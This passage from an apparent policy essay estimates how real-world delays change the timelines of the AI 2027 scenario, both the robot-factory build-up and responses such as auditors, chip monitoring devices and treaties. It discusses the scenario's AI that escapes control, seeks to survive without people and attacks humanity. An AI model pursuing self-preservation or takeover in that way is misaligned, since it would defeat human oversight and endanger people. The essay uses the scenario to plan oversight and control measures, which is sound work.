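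To add friction, the umpire could ask who will carry out each order, then roll a die to choose a duration from a range based on past cases. Suppose the players order security clearances for 200 new inspectors and the umpire rolls eight months. The inspectors would arrive with only four months of the Chinese programme left. The umpire should also roll for a Chinese order for more chips.

The umpire should set the range for each delay before play starts. Otherwise the umpire may be tempted to shorten any delay that spoils the game, much as the organisers of Millennium Challenge refloated the fleet. The Marine Corps logistics game and Crimson Contagion suggest that exercises can uncover real shortages, but exercises can't show that the umpire's durations are right.

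### A worked test: a million robots a month

A tester can combine these methods to check whether the special economic zones in *AI 2027* could make a million robots a month by December 2028, a year after superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

The tester first has to decide which event in the scenario requires the build-up. Here the killing in 2030 requires it, but the earlier loss of control does not.

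The table lists the main steps, with durations based mostly on cases covered earlier. The numbers are illustrative and are for a case where every robot is a humanoid and ordinary people manage the work.

| Step | Who must act | Low | High | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | President, Congress, states | 1 month | 12 months | The 2020 relief law; California's SB 53 |
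| Refitting car plants | Carmakers, builders | 6 months | 10 months | American refits |
| Getting from first output to full output | Managers, workers | 4 months | 19 months | Tesla in Shanghai; Willow Run |
| Making 24 times as many gear reducers | Gear makers and their suppliers | 25 months | 50 months | Wartime synthetic rubber; Epoch AI's cautious estimate |

For the reducers, the low figure assumes output grows as fast as American synthetic rubber production did during the war. The high figure comes from the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a demand shock, which is a tenfold increase over about three years. At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take 50 months.

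The first three steps happen in sequence and take 11 to 41 months, while the gear makers work in parallel from the first day. The reducers are the bottleneck in both cases, and output reaches a million a month after 25 to 50 months, between January 2030 and February 2032, which is one to three years later than in the story. If the AI still waits another 18 months before it attacks, as it does in *AI 2027*, the attack comes between mid-2031 and mid-2033 instead of in mid-2030.

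The factories alone could be ready in 11 months, just in time for the scenario's date, so critics who focus on building permits and construction are making the weaker objection.

### Stop the list of obstacles from growing forever

Gear makers don't have to wait for the factories, so a sceptic would be wrong to add up all four high figures and claim a delay of 91 months. A sceptic could also extend the estimated delay indefinitely by adding more obstacles, such as strikes, lawsuits, bad weather and a shortage of screws.

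One way to prevent this is to count only frictions with a measured delay. The others go on a separate list, without a delay estimate, until somebody finds a figure. For the robots, that list would include repairs and the testing of new designs. Leaving them out probably makes the forecast somewhat too fast, but it gives critics a reason to measure them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog told the forecasters to talk to robot designers, chip engineers and construction engineers and press them for timelines. Asking how long their last three projects took would be better still, since engineers are as prone to the planning fallacy as anyone else.

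The tester should then look just as hard for ways around each obstacle and for anything that speeds up the work. Suppose a new design needs only half as many reducers. A 12-fold increase in reducers would then be enough, which takes 19 to 39 months. In the slow case, the factories would become the bottleneck, at 41 months.

In the comments on Todd's article about robot production, one person thought another fivefold speedup from superintelligence was plausible. Another asked whether today's robots might be too clumsy for many of the tasks in making more robots. Nobody has measured the fivefold figure, so it belongs in a separate row from the main estimate.

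| Assumption | Months after December 2027 | A million robots a month by |
|---|---|---|
| The story in *AI 2027* | 12 | December 2028 |
| Human managers, current designs | 25–50 | January 2030 to February 2032 |
| Half as many scarce parts per robot | 19–41 | July 2029 to May 2031 |
| AI makes half of the work five times as fast | 15–30 | March 2029 to June 2030 |
| AI makes all of the work five times as fast | 5–10 | May to October 2028 |

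The date in *AI 2027* falls between the last two rows. By Amdahl's law, meeting it would require superintelligence to make between 65% and 95% of the work five times as fast. That share is more useful to argue about than whether the story feels too quick. Readers should find the date believable if they think most of the time goes on planning and supervision, but not if they think it goes on building and running machines.

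There may also be other routes to the same ending. An AI that wants to survive without people needs working power stations and chip factories, and nobody knows whether that takes 12 million robots a year or far fewer. It could instead keep employing people for longer. The test therefore dates only the build-up in the story, and catastrophe could come earlier.

### The same test for the response

In *AI 2027*, the leak about Agent-4 comes in October 2027, about two months before people probably lose control. The next table shows when four possible responses would be ready if work began on October 1 or nine months earlier. These dates are illustrative too.

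| Response | Who must act | Duration | Ready if begun in October 2027 | Ready if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop using a model | President, Commerce Department | Days | October 2027 | January 2027 |
| Outside auditors in American AI companies | Companies or Congress; vetting agency | 2–12 months | December 2027 to October 2028 | March 2027 to January 2028 |
| Monitoring devices for data centres | Engineers, chip companies | 12–24 months | October 2028 to October 2029 | January 2028 to January 2029 |
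| Treaty with inspections | American and Chinese governments | 21–78 months | July 2029 to April 2034 | October 2028 to July 2033 |

The figures for auditors run from the fastest clearances to a law that moves at the pace of SB 53. Those for the treaty come from New START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. (START I took almost twice as long as the slower of these.)

If nobody starts until the leak, only the order to stop is sure to arrive in time. It would then have to hold until something better was ready, and the monitoring devices would take one to two years. The order of June 2026 held for 19 days, and in the story a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The delay in the robot build-up doesn't help, because this deadline passes before the build-up starts.

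If work starts in January, auditors will probably be in place before December. The devices and the treaty still come too late in this scenario, though they could arrive in time in a slower one.

A scenario should also allow for defenders finding workarounds. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a deal with China doesn't need futuristic technology, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment that engineers could add to existing AI hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. Redesigning the chips instead would probably take more than two years.

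Both workarounds need people on site. Auditors have to understand what they are looking at, and guards and inspectors have to make sure the equipment stays correctly wired. The schedule then depends on hiring and vetting these people instead of on the engineers.

AI could also speed up this work by testing devices or drafting agreements. But in *AI 2027*, the system that could do it five times as fast doesn't arrive until December 2027, and it is the system the auditors are supposed to check. The defenders therefore have to use earlier models, while the builders of the robot factories get the full benefit of superintelligence.

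A slow response can also run out of time, because deals don't last forever. *Introducing Plan A* points out that START and New START held for a few decades before Russia suspended New START in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *AI 2040* needs its deal to hold for about ten years. If hiring inspectors takes the first three, only seven are left for making AI safe.

### Which decisions the new dates change

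Some decisions make sense whenever the danger might arrive, because they are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent and take too long to put off until the danger is obvious. Two examples are vetting a pool of inspectors in advance and building monitoring devices. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo urges companies to set up divisions to build such devices. Better air filters would be worthwhile even if they only ever stopped colds and flu.

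Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives five criteria for low-regret measures. One is that they should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. The Institute for Progress's list includes preparing verification measures through talks with China and testing protection against model theft in a government facility. Both seem worth doing whether superintelligence is two years away or ten.

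Another request on the same list is for Congress to make sure that companies have enough electricity and can build data centres in America. Whether that is a good decision seems to depend more on when takeoff happens. If takeoff is ten years away, the extra capacity mostly helps the economy, but if it's one year away, the capacity may speed up the dangerous research before anyone has learned to check it.

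Whether limits on AI research work also depends on when they start. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. Such a limit would hold back useful work for years if it came too early and do nothing if it came too late. Tying the rule to a signpost, such as measured uplift, would make more sense than tying it to a year.

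The signpost has to allow for the delay in passing the law. At the pace in Kokotajlo's simplified forecast, coding uplift above 1 grows 5.3-fold in the 12 months that a law like SB 53 takes. To have the limit in force when the Automated Coder arrives, at an uplift of 20, legislators would have to introduce the bill when uplift was only about 4.6 and many of them probably still thought the problem was far off.

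For a third group of decisions, accounting for friction reverses which choice looks best. For example, waiting for a clear warning looks sensible if the government can respond within weeks, because it avoids spending money on a danger that may never come. But waiting looks reckless if the response takes a year and the warning comes three months before the danger.

Waiving permits for robot factories could have a similar result. A government in a race with China might accept weaker oversight in exchange for speed. But in the worked test, waiving every permit wouldn't make production reach a million robots a month even a day sooner, because the factories would still be waiting for gears. The government would lose its best chance to inspect the factories without saving any time. A waiver would save time if AI or a better design removed the gear shortage. In the slow case with half as many scarce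 parts per robot, a quick waiver would save about two months, since the gears would then take 39 months and the factories 41.

Friction could also change which agreement to seek first. If inspections took no time to set up, a detailed treaty would be better than a crude ban because it would let useful AI work continue. But with the durations above, a detailed treaty takes at least 21 months, so negotiators who expect to have less time should probably start with a ban like the one in 1963 and add inspections later.
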